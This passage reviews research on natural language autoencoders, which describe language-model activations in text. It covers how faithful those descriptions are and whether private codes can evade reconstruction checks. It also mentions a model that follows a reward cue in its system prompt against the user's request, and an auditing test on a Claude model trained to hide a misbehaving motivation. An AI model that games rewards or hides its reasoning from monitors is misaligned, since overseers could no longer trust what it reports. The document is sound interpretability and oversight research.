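One way to avoid all these separate decisions is to drop the dictionary and describe the whole activation at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced Anthropic's version of this approach, natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

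An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a vector. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

after rescaling all activations to length 1.

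Training begins with a warm start, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at a random point and lists what a language model might be representing there. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists.

The next training stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with lower reconstruction errors more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new texts. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

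Explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### Whether the text became more informative

Higher explained variance doesn't necessarily make the text more informative to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran five tests in which they knew something the activation should contain and checked whether the text revealed it. Scores improved during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. That NLA had the lowest explained variance of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so explained variance is a poor way to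 compare NLAs for different models.

The tests measure progress within a training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model with access to the original passage would probably do well on all of them. The tests therefore don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader couldn't work out from the passage.

The quality of the writing declined steadily, however, and the share of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. For example, a description might get the theme of Korean historical records right but include a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

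Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the texts to test whether they had any connection to the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing the second line of a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's text for the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

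In another experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and adding the resulting vector made the model choose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures what the model believes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that because the vector is made from the edited text, adding it may work much like telling the model in its prompt that even numbers are penalised. On their weaker reading, the experiment shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

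### What a good reconstruction proves

Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "dog" for activations about cats and "cat" for activations about dogs. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the swap and rebuild every activation as well as from the correct words. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that the text carries information the reconstructor can use, but not that the sentences are true or that a person would understand them the same way. Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes in style favour the ordinary meanings of words.

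Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. These tests would not detect the swap of cats and dogs, though, because a faithful French translation would still have the wrong animal.

A reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer gives a better test. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built small NLAs for artificial stories and market scenes with exactly known facts. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto substituted an independent reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.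 True claims kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor.

Larger NLAs seem to have a different problem, which is that most details in their descriptions hardly affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a separate check, it recovered a topic known to be present only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the descriptions and collapsed when he masked their content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject.

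The details may be missing from the activation. Dingeto found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject. If so, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed texts has to guess the details, and it incurs almost no penalty for guessing wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can distinguish an NLA's description of an activation from other texts, using a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. For each pair of texts, the test selected the one from which the reconstructor produced a vector closer to the original activation. It selected the correct text in all 320 comparisons with the NLA's text for another conversation, but in only 60% of comparisons with a copy that had one claim changed. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the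 60% figure was 47% to 73%, so that result could be due to chance.

The reconstructor was affected more by new wording than by a false claim. Making a single claim in the text false, such as by changing trademark compliance to copyright compliance, increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and text from another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

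The 60% figure relies on Denamganaï's assumption that the NLA's original text is true. NLA text contains many false claims, so some comparisons are probably between two false claims, where even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The tiny change in angle is stronger evidence, since it shows that the reconstructor barely responds to such a claim, whether true or false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached a slightly more favourable result by deleting claims instead of changing them. On average, deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were noisy. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on whether a particular claim is true.

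### Changing the warm start

If reconstruction doesn't determine the text's content, the verbalizer's claims may depend heavily on what Claude wrote for the warm start. Another group tested this in 2026 by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. They used Anthropic's released code and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and varied only the instructions given to Claude.

In the mildest version, each of Claude's texts ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions. Only 9% of the texts still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200.

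In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to make only false statements about each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the researchers ran the resulting NLA and a normal one on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of their claims were true, with partial credit.

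| Warm start | Explained variance after training | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although the normal one made about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the normal one much less truthful. In this experiment, the share of true claims fell as explained variance rose.

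The false texts still contained useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and its inventions tended to stay close to the passage's subject. The last word may be enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an explained variance of 0.67, as did one that learned to imitate the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. Very different kinds of text can therefore get nearly the same score.

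It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers note that claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were true much more often. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. Yet its explained variance was only 0.61, lower than that of the NLA trained on false statements. The judge also compared claims with the passage rather than with the activation. If a model wrongly represented a text about one king as being about another, a claim that repeated this mistake would count as false even though it described the activation correctly.

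### Anthropic's stated limits

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, names false claims in the descriptions as the method's most important limitation. Readers can check claims about a passage against the passage, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings with independent methods.

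Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond the activation, and that no one can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Each NLA also reads only one layer. They expect that enough further training would produce hidden codes, although they have not seen this happen. Because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, they consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

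Despite these limits, NLAs helped in an auditing test. Automated auditors had to find the hidden motivation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

A false detail does little harm in this kind of work if the auditor can check the main idea another way. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples in the data.
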